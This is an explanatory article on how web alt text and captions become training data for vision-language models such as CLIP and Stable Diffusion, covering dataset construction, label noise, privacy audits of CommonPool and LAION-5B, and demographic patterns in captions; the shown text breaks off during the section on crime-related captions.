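# How Captions and Alt Text Shape What AI Models Associate with People

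## How web text becomes a training caption

Vision-language models are AI systems that connect pictures with words. Some search photographs by description, some generate pictures from prompts, and some answer questions about pictures that users upload. Developers usually train them on images paired with text, called captions. A training set may hold hundreds of millions or billions of these pairs, far more than people could write captions for, so developers gather the text from the web. Most of it is alt text, a short description that a page's author can attach to an image in the page's code.

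When alt text contains a person's name, occupation, gender or ethnicity, the model trains on that word together with the picture. If an image generator can draw an actor by name, or draws mostly men for "engineer", part of the reason may be text that someone typed on a web page years earlier or that software filled in automatically.

Companies often keep their training data secret, so the best-documented route from web page to model is through a few open datasets. These are LAION-400M and LAION-5B, from the non-profit research organisation LAION, and CommonPool, which a group of mostly academic researchers built for a project called DataComp. An invented photograph can illustrate this route.

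### One photograph and the text around it

Suppose an engineering firm has a staff page with a headshot of Berit Halloway, who does not exist. The page's code contains this tag:

```
<img src="/uploads/bhalloway_headshot_03.jpg" alt="Berit Halloway, structural engineer">
```

The page's title is "Our people, Corran Bridges", and the text under the photograph is "Berit on site, spring 2018". A person would probably use all of this text to work out who is in the picture, but the open datasets take only the alt text.

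Alt text has two uses that predate AI training. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* that screen readers can read it aloud to people who cannot see the image, and search engines can use it to index a page without analysing the picture. Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) note in *Who's in and who's out?* that many site owners write alt text more for search rankings than for accuracy, and some of it describes the picture badly or not at all.

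The filename stays out of the training caption as long as somebody has written alt text. When nobody has, publishing software may supply it. WordPress, a widely used publishing system, did so until version 4.7. The bug report *WordPress image's title is not alt*, by odie2, and the discussion below it document the rule. If an editor inserted an image and left the alt field empty, the software copied in the visible caption, or the image's title if there was no caption. That title often came from the filename, and one contributor showed how an image could end up with the alt text "456789.jpg". Under this rule, if Halloway's photograph had no alt text of its own, its alt text would have become "Berit on site, spring 2018", or something like "bhalloway_headshot_03" if it had no visible caption either.

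The developers removed the fallback because it made screen readers read out camera numbers. But the editor had written the copied text into the post, so older posts could still contain it, and CommonPool draws on crawls that go back to 2014. WordPress domains are among the most common sources in the sample examined in *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023). Some site owners still copy filenames on purpose. The WordPress plugin *Auto Image Attributes From Filename With Bulk Updater* writes the filename into the alt text, title, caption and description of new uploads and images already in the library.

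WordPress also still puts the filename in an image's title field at upload, as drw158 pointed out in *Consider leaving title field blank as default for images in library*. This matters little because the open datasets ignore title attributes. Other contributors also replied that the field is a label for the site's own media library and that the core software does not print it as a title attribute on the page, although at least one plugin does.

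### From the page to a list of links

Common Crawl, a non-profit, has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot roughly every month. Snapshots from around 2022 each covered about three billion pages. For every page, it provides the full code, a plain-text extract and a metadata file in a format called WAT. According to Skeptric's *Extracing Text, Metadata and Data from Common Crawl*, the WAT files are about a third of the size of the full record because they leave out the page's content. They keep the page title and the links, including links to images. According to the documentation of a WAT-reading program on pkg.go.dev (2026), a link's entry can hold its position in the code, address, text, title attribute and alt text.

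Dataset builders work from the WAT files and pick out two items, the address of the image and the alt text. For the Halloway page this gives the following:

| Text on the page | In the WAT file? | In the training caption? |
|---|---|---|
| Alt text: "Berit Halloway, structural engineer" | Yes | Yes, as the whole caption |
| Filename: "bhalloway_headshot_03.jpg" | Yes, inside the image's address | Only if software copied it into the alt text |
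| Page title: "Our people, Corran Bridges" | Yes | No |
| Title attribute, where a page has one | Yes | No |
| Visible caption: "Berit on site, spring 2018" | No | Only if software copied it into the alt text |

Turning web text into training captions is cheap, and nobody reads the captions during the process. PyPI's *Easily convert common crawl to image caption set using pyspark* describes a tool that does this and estimates that producing a dataset like LAION-5B takes about 30,000 hours of processor-core time, which costs $1,200.

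The next step, deduplication, removes repeated combinations of address and text. CommonPool's builders did not compare the images themselves at this stage, so, as Gadre and colleagues acknowledge, identical images with the same caption all stay in if their addresses differ. If Halloway's firm, a conference and a trade magazine each host a copy of her headshot, the dataset can contain three pairs that link her name to her face. A widely copied press photograph of a celebrity can appear far more often.

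The builders then try to download each image and drop what looks useless. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) removed pairs with fewer than five characters of alt text or less than five kilobytes of image data. LAION-5B uses the same minimums and adds a language detector, which sorts captions into English, other languages and no clear language. Its builders found mostly short texts in the last group, such as the names of products and places. A caption that reads only "Berit Halloway" might well be put there too, and it would then be missing from the training data of a model that uses only the English group. Adding "structural engineer" gives the detector more evidence that the caption is in English.

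The builders finally publish a table. LAION's *Questions, answered* describes its datasets as indexes to the internet, lists of image addresses with the alt texts found there. LAION-5B's table also gives each image's size, a score for how well the image matches the text, and scores from detectors for watermarks and sexual content. Halloway's photograph remains on the firm's server, so anyone who wants to train on it has to download it again. If the firm has deleted it by then, the pair drops out of the training data.

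CommonPool's download tool blurs every face that a detector found, unless the user switches this off, which Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) describe as easy to do in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. If the detector found Halloway's face and the user keeps the default setting, Halloway's name is paired with a blurred face. The curators found that blurring made little difference to image classification, but expected that it could do more harm to a generative model, particularly one that has to draw faces.

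### How CLIP ties a name to a picture

The last step in making the LAION datasets is to filter the image-text pairs with CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP scores how well an image and a text match. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

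Training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns by telling right pairings from wrong ones. Take a batch of *N* image-text pairs and compute the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image *i* with every text *j*. The *N* true pairs should score high and the other $N^2-N$ combinations low. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

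The first fraction is image *i*'s score with its own caption as a share of its total score across all captions in the batch. The second is caption *i*'s score with its own image as a share of its total score across all images in the batch. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect these shares. OpenAI set it to 0.07 at the start of training, which then adjusted it along with the model's other parameters.

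For a worked example, put Halloway in a batch of three with a colleague, Colm Ferrant, and a kettle. Suppose the similarities early in training are these:

| | "Berit Halloway, structural engineer" | "Colm Ferrant, structural engineer" | "red enamel kettle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halloway's headshot | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Ferrant's headshot | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Photograph of a kettle | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

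With τ set to 0.1 to keep the numbers round, the first row becomes 3.0, 2.8 and 0.5. The exponentials are 20.1, 16.4 and 1.6, so for Halloway's headshot, her own caption gets 53% of the total, Ferrant's 43% and the kettle's 4%. For the kettle's photograph, its own caption gets 86%. The loss for the whole batch is 0.479, nearly all of it from the two engineers.

Both captions contain the occupation, so only the names distinguish the two engineers on the text side. If training raises the similarities of their matching image-caption pairs to 0.40 and lowers those of the mismatched pairs to 0.10, the model assigns the headshot's correct caption a probability of 93%, and the loss drops to 0.102.

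The direction of that movement follows from the formula. Leaving aside the rescaling that keeps all vectors at length one, a training step moves the vector of Halloway's caption in proportion to

$$0.47\,x_{\text{Halloway}}-0.43\,x_{\text{Ferrant}}-0.06\,x_{\text{kettle}}$$

where each *x* is the vector of a photograph. The caption moves towards her picture and away from Ferrant's, with almost equal force. Ferrant's caption moves the opposite way. If one pretends that a caption's vector is simply the sum of its words (a real text encoder is more complicated), the words "structural engineer" receive both pushes. These nearly cancel, and what remains is a weak pull of 0.04 towards each headshot. So the name goes to what sets one photograph apart, while the occupation goes to what photographs of engineers have in common. If most of them show men, that is part of what they have in common.

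The loss has no term for faces, however. If the dataset has only one photograph of Halloway, and there is a yellow crane behind her, the crane distinguishes her from Ferrant as well as her face does. Her face becomes the most reliable feature to associate with her name only when the dataset has different photographs under that name, with different backgrounds.

OpenAI trained CLIP in batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, so the model had to pick out each image's caption from thousands of others, some of which probably also described engineers. The full training set had 400 million pairs, and the model went through it 32 times. OpenAI never released this set, and most replications use LAION's data instead, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes. Radford and colleagues say only that the pairs came from publicly available sources on the internet, so it is unclear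 how much of the text was alt text.

They do describe how they chose the pairs. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, along with the titles of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Many such articles are about people, so the name of someone famous enough could be a query. Someone like Halloway could enter CLIP's dataset only through a caption that matched another query, such as "engineer".

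### Filtering with CLIP

Dataset builders run a trained CLIP model over every downloaded pair, compute the similarity of the image and its alt text, and discard pairs that score below a cut-off. For LAION-400M, Schuhmann and colleagues set the cut-off after inspecting examples by eye. The CommonPool project lets users experiment with their own filters. It publishes the pool without a CLIP filter but with the scores attached, and also offers a filtered subset called DataComp-1B.

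| Dataset | CLIP cut-off | Pairs in the result |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.30 | 413 million |
| LAION-5B | 0.28 for English, 0.26 for the rest | 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion English |
| CommonPool | None | 12.8 billion |
| DataComp-1B | CLIP score, combined with a second filter | 1.4 billion |

Most candidate image-text pairs never reach the final dataset. For LAION-5B, CLIP filtering removed around 90% of about 50 billion candidates. CommonPool began with 88 billion distinct pairs of image URL and alt text. Its builders tried to download about 40 billion of them and got 16.8 billion. Filtering out sexual and toxic content left 13.6 billion, and removing images that resembled test data left 13.1 billion, from which the builders drew the final 12.8 billion at random. CommonPool and LAION-5B overlap considerably because both come from Common Crawl. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December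 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and in August 2024 released Re-LAION-5B, a version without the links to the detected material.

The filter affects names as well as spam. If Halloway's alt text scores 0.25 against her photograph, the filter drops the pair from LAION-5B, even though the caption is correct. The caption "woman in a hard hat on a bridge" might score 0.31 and stay, but it leaves out her name. OpenAI's CLIP has probably never learned her face, so her name does little to raise the score, which depends mostly on the rest of the caption. For a film star whose name and face CLIP has learned, the name itself can raise the score above the threshold. This suggests that the filter favours names CLIP learned from OpenAI's undisclosed training data, although that is an inference from the mechanism and not a measurement. Hong and colleagues measured what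 the filter keeps and discards, and found that it treats demographic groups unequally.

### From caption to generated picture

CLIP can match a face with a name, but it cannot draw. Image generators of the diffusion type learn to draw by removing noise from pictures. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Robin Rombach and colleagues set out the design that led to Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. One network first compresses a training photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, *z*. The training program picks a random stage *t* and adds random noise ε to the grid, more noise for later stages. The main network then receives the noisy grid $z_t$, the stage, and the caption *y* in encoded form, *c*(*y*), and has to predict the noise. Training reduces the average squared error:

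$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,c(y))\rVert^2\right]$$

The caption enters the network through cross-attention. The text encoder turns each word or word fragment in the caption into a vector. In several layers, the network compares the features at each location in the image grid with these vectors, then mixes the vectors into that location, giving more weight to those that fit its features better.

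The name in a caption matters most when heavy noise hides who the person is, because the caption is then the best remaining clue. When there is little noise, the face is still visible and the caption adds almost nothing. If "Berit Halloway" repeatedly appears with the same face, the network can lower its error by favouring that face whenever the name appears. Learning this association barely lowers the error if the name appears only once in two billion pairs.

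To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, encodes the user's prompt with the same text encoder, and removes the predicted noise step by step. A prompt is thus a caption for a picture that does not exist yet, and it works to the extent that it resembles captions from training. Most systems also strengthen its effect with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

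$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+g\,\left[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y))-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

The sample code in the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, which published the model, sets the guidance scale *g* to 7.5. To prepare the later v1-3 and v1-4 versions for guidance, the developers withheld the caption from 10% of training examples, so that the network also learned to work without one.

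A name is therefore useful as a prompt only if training tied it to something visible, because guidance amplifies that association. Without one, the name changes the prediction little and guidance has little to amplify, but the user still gets a picture of somebody. If "Berit" appears in captions for pictures of other people, the generator may produce a stranger who looks like a blend of them, with a sex and an apparent origin suggested by the first name alone.

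In many text-to-image systems, captions shape both the text encoder, which turns words into vectors, and the image generator, which draws from those vectors. Rombach and colleagues trained both parts of their original text-to-image model together on LAION-400M, so the same captions shaped both. For Stable Diffusion v1, CompVis used the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, kept it fixed, and trained only the image generator on the English part of LAION-5B and subsets of it. The captions in OpenAI's undisclosed dataset had therefore already determined which vectors a name produces, while LAION's captions determined what the generator draws from them. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) added a second text encoder in *SDXL*, which can complicate this further.

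This makes it harder to trace an association to its source or remove it. Deleting every LAION caption with Halloway's name would not change the text encoder. If OpenAI's data had tied her name to her appearance, the encoder's vectors for her name might still be close to those for similar-looking people, whom the generator can draw. The image network can also learn to link a face to a name that CLIP never connected with one, because the encoder passes on a separate vector for each fragment of the text, so the network can still distinguish the name. Inspecting LAION therefore covers only part of the text that shaped Stable Diffusion v1. More recent generators may rely even less directly on the original web text, since some developers now have a model rewrite the captions before training.

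Multimodal assistants, the chatbots that accept pictures, work in the other direction, from image to text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes their three parts as a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. Web captions can enter training through the visual encoder, if it was trained like CLIP, and through the image-text pairs used to train the parts to work together.

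## What alt text and captions contain: names, errors and personal data

LAION and the DataComp project published the captions in their datasets, so outsiders can compare the text with the pictures, though there is too much for anyone to read in full. Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, calculated that looking at each image in LAION-5B for one second would take 781 years of full-time work. So researchers read samples, search for particular names, or study the websites that supply the most captions.

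### Who writes alt text, and why

Buschek and Thorp investigated LAION-5B for Knowing Machines, a research project on how people build and use training data. They found that three websites supply about 6% of the dataset's image-text pairs: Pinterest with nearly 155 million, the shop platform Shopify with 140 million, and the presentation-sharing site SlidePlayer with 72 million.

How and why alt text gets added varies across these sites. Shopify merchants often write it to rank higher on Google. Pinterest displays it as the caption under a picture, so users learned to write it before posting. SlidePlayer seems to add it automatically from the words on the slide.

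Buschek and Thorp argue that alt text most often describes what site owners want algorithms to see. One of their examples is a shop's picture with the alt text "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear", which helps a search engine match buyers with the product but leaves out anybody who might be wearing the sunglasses. They base their argument on examples and the habits of a few large platforms. They did not count how many captions fit the description, so "most often" is their judgement.

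### Missing text and filenames

HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), which draws on a monthly crawl of 17 million websites, reports that about 13–14% of images had no alt attribute and another 30% had an empty one, which is correct only for decorative images. A further 20% had text of ten characters or fewer. The LAION datasets and CommonPool leave out images without alt text.

A filename in the alt field does more damage, because the image then enters the pool with a poor caption. HTTP Archive found that about 8.5% of alt texts end in a file extension such as .jpg or .png. The share that are filenames is probably higher, since some software drops the extension before it copies the name.

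WebAIM, an accessibility organisation that surveys a million home pages every year, used a broader category in 2025. It classed 11% of alt texts as questionable or repetitive, which includes filenames, words like "image" or "blank", and text that repeats what is next to the picture. Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* gives a figure of 10.8% for the 2026 survey.

These surveys describe a newer web than the one LAION-5B and CommonPool came from, which dates from 2022 or earlier. Filenames may have been more common as alt text then. *Wagtail accessibility statistics for GAAD 2026* (Colas, 2026) reports that on sites using the publishing system Wagtail, the share of images with a likely filename as alt text fell from 29.9% to 13.7% in two years. Colas, who works on Wagtail, credits new tools that help editors write alt text. If that is right, the number of filenames in a dataset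 depends partly on which publishing software was popular when the pages were crawled.

Before collecting their own data for CLIP, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI considered YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million photographs with titles and descriptions. Many of the titles were automatically generated filenames like "20160716_113957.JPG", and some of the descriptions were camera exposure settings. Only 15 million photographs had a title or description in ordinary English.

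Camera-generated filenames contain almost no information about the picture, but a filename that a person typed can be quite informative. For example, "berit-halloway-headshot.jpg" would be a better caption for Halloway's photograph than much of the alt text that people write on purpose.

### How captions about people go wrong

Researchers call wrong, irrelevant or incomplete captions label noise. Some of the best descriptions of it come from face recognition, where developers built datasets by searching the web for a person's name and saving the faces that came up. The labels are only names, but they depend on the same kind of web text as captions do.

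*WebFace260M* (2021) describes a collection of 260 million faces of 4 million people, found through Google's image search. After cleaning, 42 million faces of 2 million people remained. The paper also cites estimates that noise made up more than 30% of the labels in one older dataset and more than 50% in another.

Sometimes an image is labeled with the wrong person's name. *A Method for Curation of Web-Scraped Face Image Datasets* (2020) gives the example of a dataset of Asian faces in which the folder for the table-tennis player Ma Long included pictures of his teammate Zhang Jike. The paper describes such mix-ups between teammates or co-stars as common, presumably because web pages about one often show the other.

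*The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise* (2018) tested how this kind of error affects face recognition by adding errors to a fairly clean dataset at rates of 10%, 20% and 50%. Swapping names between people in the dataset reduced accuracy more than adding pictures of outsiders did. The result may not carry over exactly to CLIP and image generators, which learn differently, but it suggests they could have a similar problem. Each picture of Zhang Jike captioned with Ma Long's name would strengthen the link between that name and the wrong face, and a generator might then draw either man or a mixture of the two.

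Some captions name a person who is not in the picture. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, searched LAION's captions for Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the mother of Tom Cruise, and found that some of the pictures did not show her. They estimate that, on average, the people and art styles they studied appear in about 60% of the images whose captions mention them. A model trained on such pairs will associate the name with whatever the pictures show, or with nothing specific if the pictures have nothing in common.

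Alt text for presentation slides may name people the slides don't show. Buschek and Thorp found that the pairs with the highest CLIP scores in LAION-5B were mostly pictures containing writing, with alt text that matched it. If SlidePlayer hosted a title slide with the speaker's name but no face, and copied the words into the alt text, the pair would probably pass the CLIP filter easily. The model would then learn what the name looks like in print.

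A name can also belong to something other than the person in the picture. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) found an actress labeled with the name of her television character, Neela Rasgotra, and the singer Philip Labonte labeled with the name of his band, All That Remains. These labels are wrong for face recognition but may be useful for an image generator, since a user who types a character's name probably wants the character.

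When a photograph shows several people and the caption names only one, the name could refer to any of them, even if the caption is correct. Verma and colleagues counted 706 images of the celebrity Cacee Cobb in the training data, and she was alone in only six. Sofia Hellqvist was alone in 67 of 1,296. In principle, a model can learn which face belongs to the name if that face recurs with different companions. But the generator they tested drew Cobb poorly, and Verma and colleagues suspect that the group photographs were the reason.

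Namesakes also put several people under one name. In an example from *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, the actresses Zoë Lister and Zoe Lister-Jones shared a label. An image generator trained on that data might produce a face somewhere between the two.

One person can also appear under several names. Verma and colleagues found 172 images of the actress Thandiwe Newton under that spelling and 12,177 under the older "Thandie Newton". This probably did little harm, because the text encoder turned the two spellings into nearly identical vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. A stage name that looks nothing like the person's legal name would be harder to connect to it.

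Product text usually doesn't mention the person in the photo. An AI model can learn what the product looks like from the caption about heart-shaped sunglasses, and if someone is wearing them, it learns her appearance as part of the product's. A brand that always photographs the same woman could therefore tie her face to the brand's name without her name ever entering the training data. Buschek and Thorp did not test for this, but it follows from how CLIP and diffusion models learn.

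Finally, some captions give no meaningful information about the person in the picture. *FaceID-6M* (2025), which presents a dataset for generating portraits, reports finding such captions in LAION. The text was filtered with a list of words for people, nationalities and ethnic groups, and a name-recognition program was used to discard captions without a name. These filters remove uninformative text, but they cannot detect an incorrect name. A caption with Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name would pass the name filter whether or not she was in the picture.

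The CLIP filter cannot be relied on to remove these errors either. According to Buschek and Thorp, 16% of the images in LAION-5B score within 0.01 of the cut-off that LAION chose. Raising the cut-off by that small amount would have removed about 937 million image-caption pairs.

### The CommonPool privacy audit

A caption can be accurate and still reveal something private. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded the small version of CommonPool, a random 0.1% of the full pool (12.8 million image-text pairs), to find out how much personal information it contained. They used the default settings, which blur faces. About 21% of the images failed to download, for reasons such as dead links and websites refusing access. The captions of those images are still in the published table, so a person's name can remain there after the photograph is deleted from the original website.

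The researchers used one program to extract any text visible in the pictures and another, Microsoft's Presidio, to flag names, addresses, identification numbers and other personal details in the captions and the extracted text. They then checked the flagged examples by hand in the categories they wanted to study and counted only those they could confirm, because Presidio made many mistakes, such as labelling random strings of digits as account numbers.

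Presidio flagged a name in 1.3 million captions, or about one in ten. Hong and colleagues also searched the captions and the text in the images for a list of about 48,000 well-known people, and found them in roughly 113,000 image-caption pairs. Donald Trump came up more than twice as often as anyone else. Even if only a fifth of Presidio's flags were correct, most captions with names would be about people not on that list.

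Some captions combine a full name with sensitive information. The researchers confirmed 142 image-text pairs in which the text linked a named person to a religion, a race or ethnicity, or a sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed a face, but CommonPool's face detector marked a face for blurring in only 119. Many of the pairs came from news articles. In one case, a high-school student gave an interview about a queer event and supplied the photograph for the article. The student presumably agreed to appear in the news, but agreeing to that is not the same as agreeing to appear in a training set.

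The images also showed credit cards with their security codes, driver's licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. Hong and colleagues list the kinds of document they confirmed and describe individual cases, but do not give a total. Presidio flagged possible government identification numbers in 4,100 captions and in the text on 2,800 images, but its error rate makes these counts a poor substitute for a confirmed total. One confirmed case was a military document with a social security number. An account in the person's own name had posted it on social media, but CommonPool's copy came from another website, so deleting the original post would not have removed the document from CommonPool.

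To count job applications, the researchers searched the writing in the images for words such as "resume", "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter". They got 3,770 matches, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After they discarded illegible pages, fake people and pictures that were not applications, 805 remained. They then searched for each applicant online and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. They found the applicants for 168 documents, usually on LinkedIn. Of these documents, 112 included a physical address. Some gave a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

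Because the sample was random, the researchers could estimate how many such documents the full pool contains. If a sample of *n* pairs contains *k* documents, a pool of *N* pairs should contain about *Nk*/*n*. For a rare item, the random error in *k* is roughly its square root, so the range is approximately

$$\frac{N}{n}\left(k\pm z\sqrt{k}\right)$$

Here *N*/*n* is 1,000 and *k* is 168, which gives an estimate of 168,000. For a single 95% confidence interval, *z* would be 1.96, but Hong and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which widens each interval when a study reports several. With three intervals, *z* is about 2.4, and the formula gives 137,000 to 199,000, almost exactly the range they report.

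| What they looked for | Pairs searched | Found | Estimate for all of CommonPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications of people with an online presence | 12.8 million | 168 | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Pairs from websites in US child-privacy programmes | 12.8 million | 315 | 272,000 to 358,000 |
| Images with human faces that CommonPool's detector missed | 100,000 | 854 | 100 to 119 million |

The estimate for job applications is low in one respect, because the search missed documents that use other words or languages, or that belong to people with no public profile. But it counts images rather than people, so it may include the same person more than once. Twenty of the 168 documents appeared on more than one image-hosting site.

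The second row of the table counts all 315 pairs from websites that have joined a programme for complying with US rules on children's privacy. Most of these pairs are not personal. Only 14 showed a child's face, and 14 contained a name. The most troubling example came from a keyword search instead, and showed a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption.

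For the third row, the researchers ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random pairs. In 1,445 of them, it found a face where CommonPool's own detector had found none. The researchers checked these images by hand and confirmed human faces in 854; the rest were drawings or mistakes. Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 pixels and might be hard to recognise, but 52 of the 854 came with a name, in the caption or in the image. The same scaling would put nearly seven million pairs with both a missed face and a name in the whole pool, although Hong and colleagues do not give that figure.

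### Children in LAION-5B

Human Rights Watch (2024) searched LAION-5B for photographs of children whom a stranger could identify. In June it reported finding 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states. One showed a two-year-old girl touching the fingers of her newborn sister. The caption and the information embedded in the file revealed both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born.

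A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) added 190 photographs from every Australian state and territory. One showed two boys in front of a mural, with a caption that gave their full names, their ages (three and four) and the name of their preschool. Human Rights Watch could find no other information about the boys online. Other captions identified children as members of particular First Nations peoples.

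In some cases the child's name was in the image's web address, not the caption. This makes little difference to privacy, because the published table contains both, but models train on the caption and not the address. Hong and colleagues also found full names and exact locations in the metadata embedded in image files, but models don't train on that metadata either.

A photograph can be private without any name attached. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* describes how an artist, Lapine, found two photographs of her face in LAION-5B that a doctor had taken for her medical file in 2013. The photographs had no identifying text, so LAION was unlikely at the time to act on a removal request. A model could learn from her face but would have no name to connect it with.

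By September 2024, Human Rights Watch had found 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset (*720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse*, 2024). It had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the data and considers these counts far too low.

That is very likely true, but these numbers can't be used to make the kind of estimate that Hong and colleagues made. In the Brazilian case, 0.0001% of 5.85 billion is 5,850 pairs. If the 170 photographs had come from a random sample of that size, LAION-5B would contain about 170 million photographs of Brazilian children, which is implausible. The researchers must have looked where they expected to find children. Their cases prove that such photographs and captions were in the dataset but are of little use for estimating how many there were.

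### What a model may have learned from them

Finding a name and a face together in a dataset does not prove that a model learned to connect them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this for personal information in general. The pair may not have been used in training, and even if it was, a single example has little influence unless the data contains other copies of it.

Human Rights Watch goes further and argues that models trained on LAION-5B can reproduce exact copies of their training material, including photographs of real people. LAION confirmed that the children's photographs were in the dataset but disputed that models could reproduce personal data verbatim.

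Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers got various diffusion models to reproduce more than a thousand of their training images. Verma and colleagues note that duplicates make such copying more likely. A celebrity's press photograph is therefore at greater risk than the picture of the two boys at the mural, which may have been in the dataset only once.

The boys' names were exposed in any case, because anyone with a copy of the table could search its captions. Someone would have to test a model to find out whether it would recognise the boys, or draw them if a user typed their names, because reading the dataset cannot show this.

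## What captions say about groups of people

Captions can associate the word "engineer" with men even if no single caption is sexist, because the pattern lies in thousands of image-text pairs taken together. To find such patterns, auditors need to know which groups the people pictured belong to as well as which words accompany the pictures, but captions seldom include that information. The phrase "structural engineer" doesn't indicate Halloway's gender, and her first name, Berit, does so only for readers who know it is usually a woman's name.

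Earlier audits examined small parts of a dataset, or guessed gender from the pronouns in captions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the 91% of the dataset that they could still download in September 2022.

### Labelling 200 million people

The researchers used a program to draw a box around every person it detected, which produced 277 million boxes. They dropped any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels stopped agreeing well with human ones below that size. About 200 million boxes in 108 million images remained. A human annotator checked 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In 10% the program had boxed something that was not a person, and in 7.5% it had missed somebody.

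Labeling 200 million people by hand is impractical, so Girrbach and colleagues trained one classifier for gender and another for race or ethnicity, using labels from other AI models. For gender, they had three multimodal models, InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6, classify three million boxes as showing only men, only women, both, or no clear sign of either. All three gave the same answer for about 73% of the boxes. The researchers took 25,000 images per answer from this set, but they accepted less than full agreement for some of the mixed pictures, where full agreement was rare.

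The gender classifier matched the agreed label in 97% of the images held back for testing. Those images were easy, since three models had already agreed on their labels. On two other datasets, the classifier matched human labels 95% and 90% of the time.

For race, they used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. They searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms to collect a million candidate boxes per category. A box qualified only if all three models assigned it the category that its caption suggested. 33.5% of the Black candidates qualified, but only 2.7% of the Latino ones did.

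The classifier learned the label "Middle Eastern" from pictures of people with captions that mentioned places such as Iraq or Syria. It works only from the crop around each person, but that crop can include a uniform or a rifle. If many of the training pictures showed soldiers, the classifier may treat a rifle as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern, which would exaggerate any link later found between that group and violent words.

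Two people then labelled 648 images, chosen to cover all the predicted groups. They never disagreed with the classifier about whether someone was a man or a woman, only about whether the picture was clear enough to tell or showed both men and women. The classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden.

For race, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

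$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.638 between the humans and the classifier, and was 0.654 between the two humans. If the seven categories and "unclear" were equally common, chance agreement would be 12.5%, and a kappa of 0.654 would mean the two humans chose the same label for about 70% of the images.

The classifier therefore agrees with a person almost as well as another person does, but people often disagree with each other. They had the most trouble telling White, Latino and Middle Eastern people apart, and distinguishing East Asian from Southeast Asian people. The check only partly protects against the rifle problem, because a human annotator may draw the same conclusion from the rifle.

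### Who is in the pictures

About 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Girrbach and colleagues write that this imbalance explains why CLIP models treat men as the default gender. It may contribute, but we can't tell from a count whether a balanced dataset would have produced a different default.

About 28% of the boxes show people labelled White, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label, so people labelled White make up most of the rest. Their true share is probably higher, because the classifier mislabelled White people as "unclear" more often than other people.

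The country names in captions also skew towards English-speaking and industrialised countries, with some exceptions. Among images that show a person, about 603,000 captions mention the United States and 602,000 mention India. The imbalance is not limited to LAION. When the researchers ran their classifiers on CC12M, a separate web dataset of 12 million image-caption pairs, they found a similar mix of people, with somewhat more labelled White.

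### Captions with crime words

Girrbach and colleagues next collected every image whose caption contained any of 63 words related to crime, such as "burglar", "terrorist", "fraud" and "arrest". They discarded images in which the people's identity was unclear or mixed. For each group, they compared its share of the remaining images with its share of the dataset as a whole, and calculated the relative change:

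$$\Delta=\frac{p_{\text{crime}}-p_{\text{all}}}{p_{\text{all}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the group's share doubled, and −0.5 means that it halved.

For men the value was 0.57, an increase of 57%. The box counts give a rough sense of scale. Of the boxes labelled male or female, 42/(42 + 35), or 54.5%, are male. A 57% increase would raise men's share to 54.5 × 1.57, or about 86%, and lower women's share from 45.5% to about 14%, a drop of 68%.

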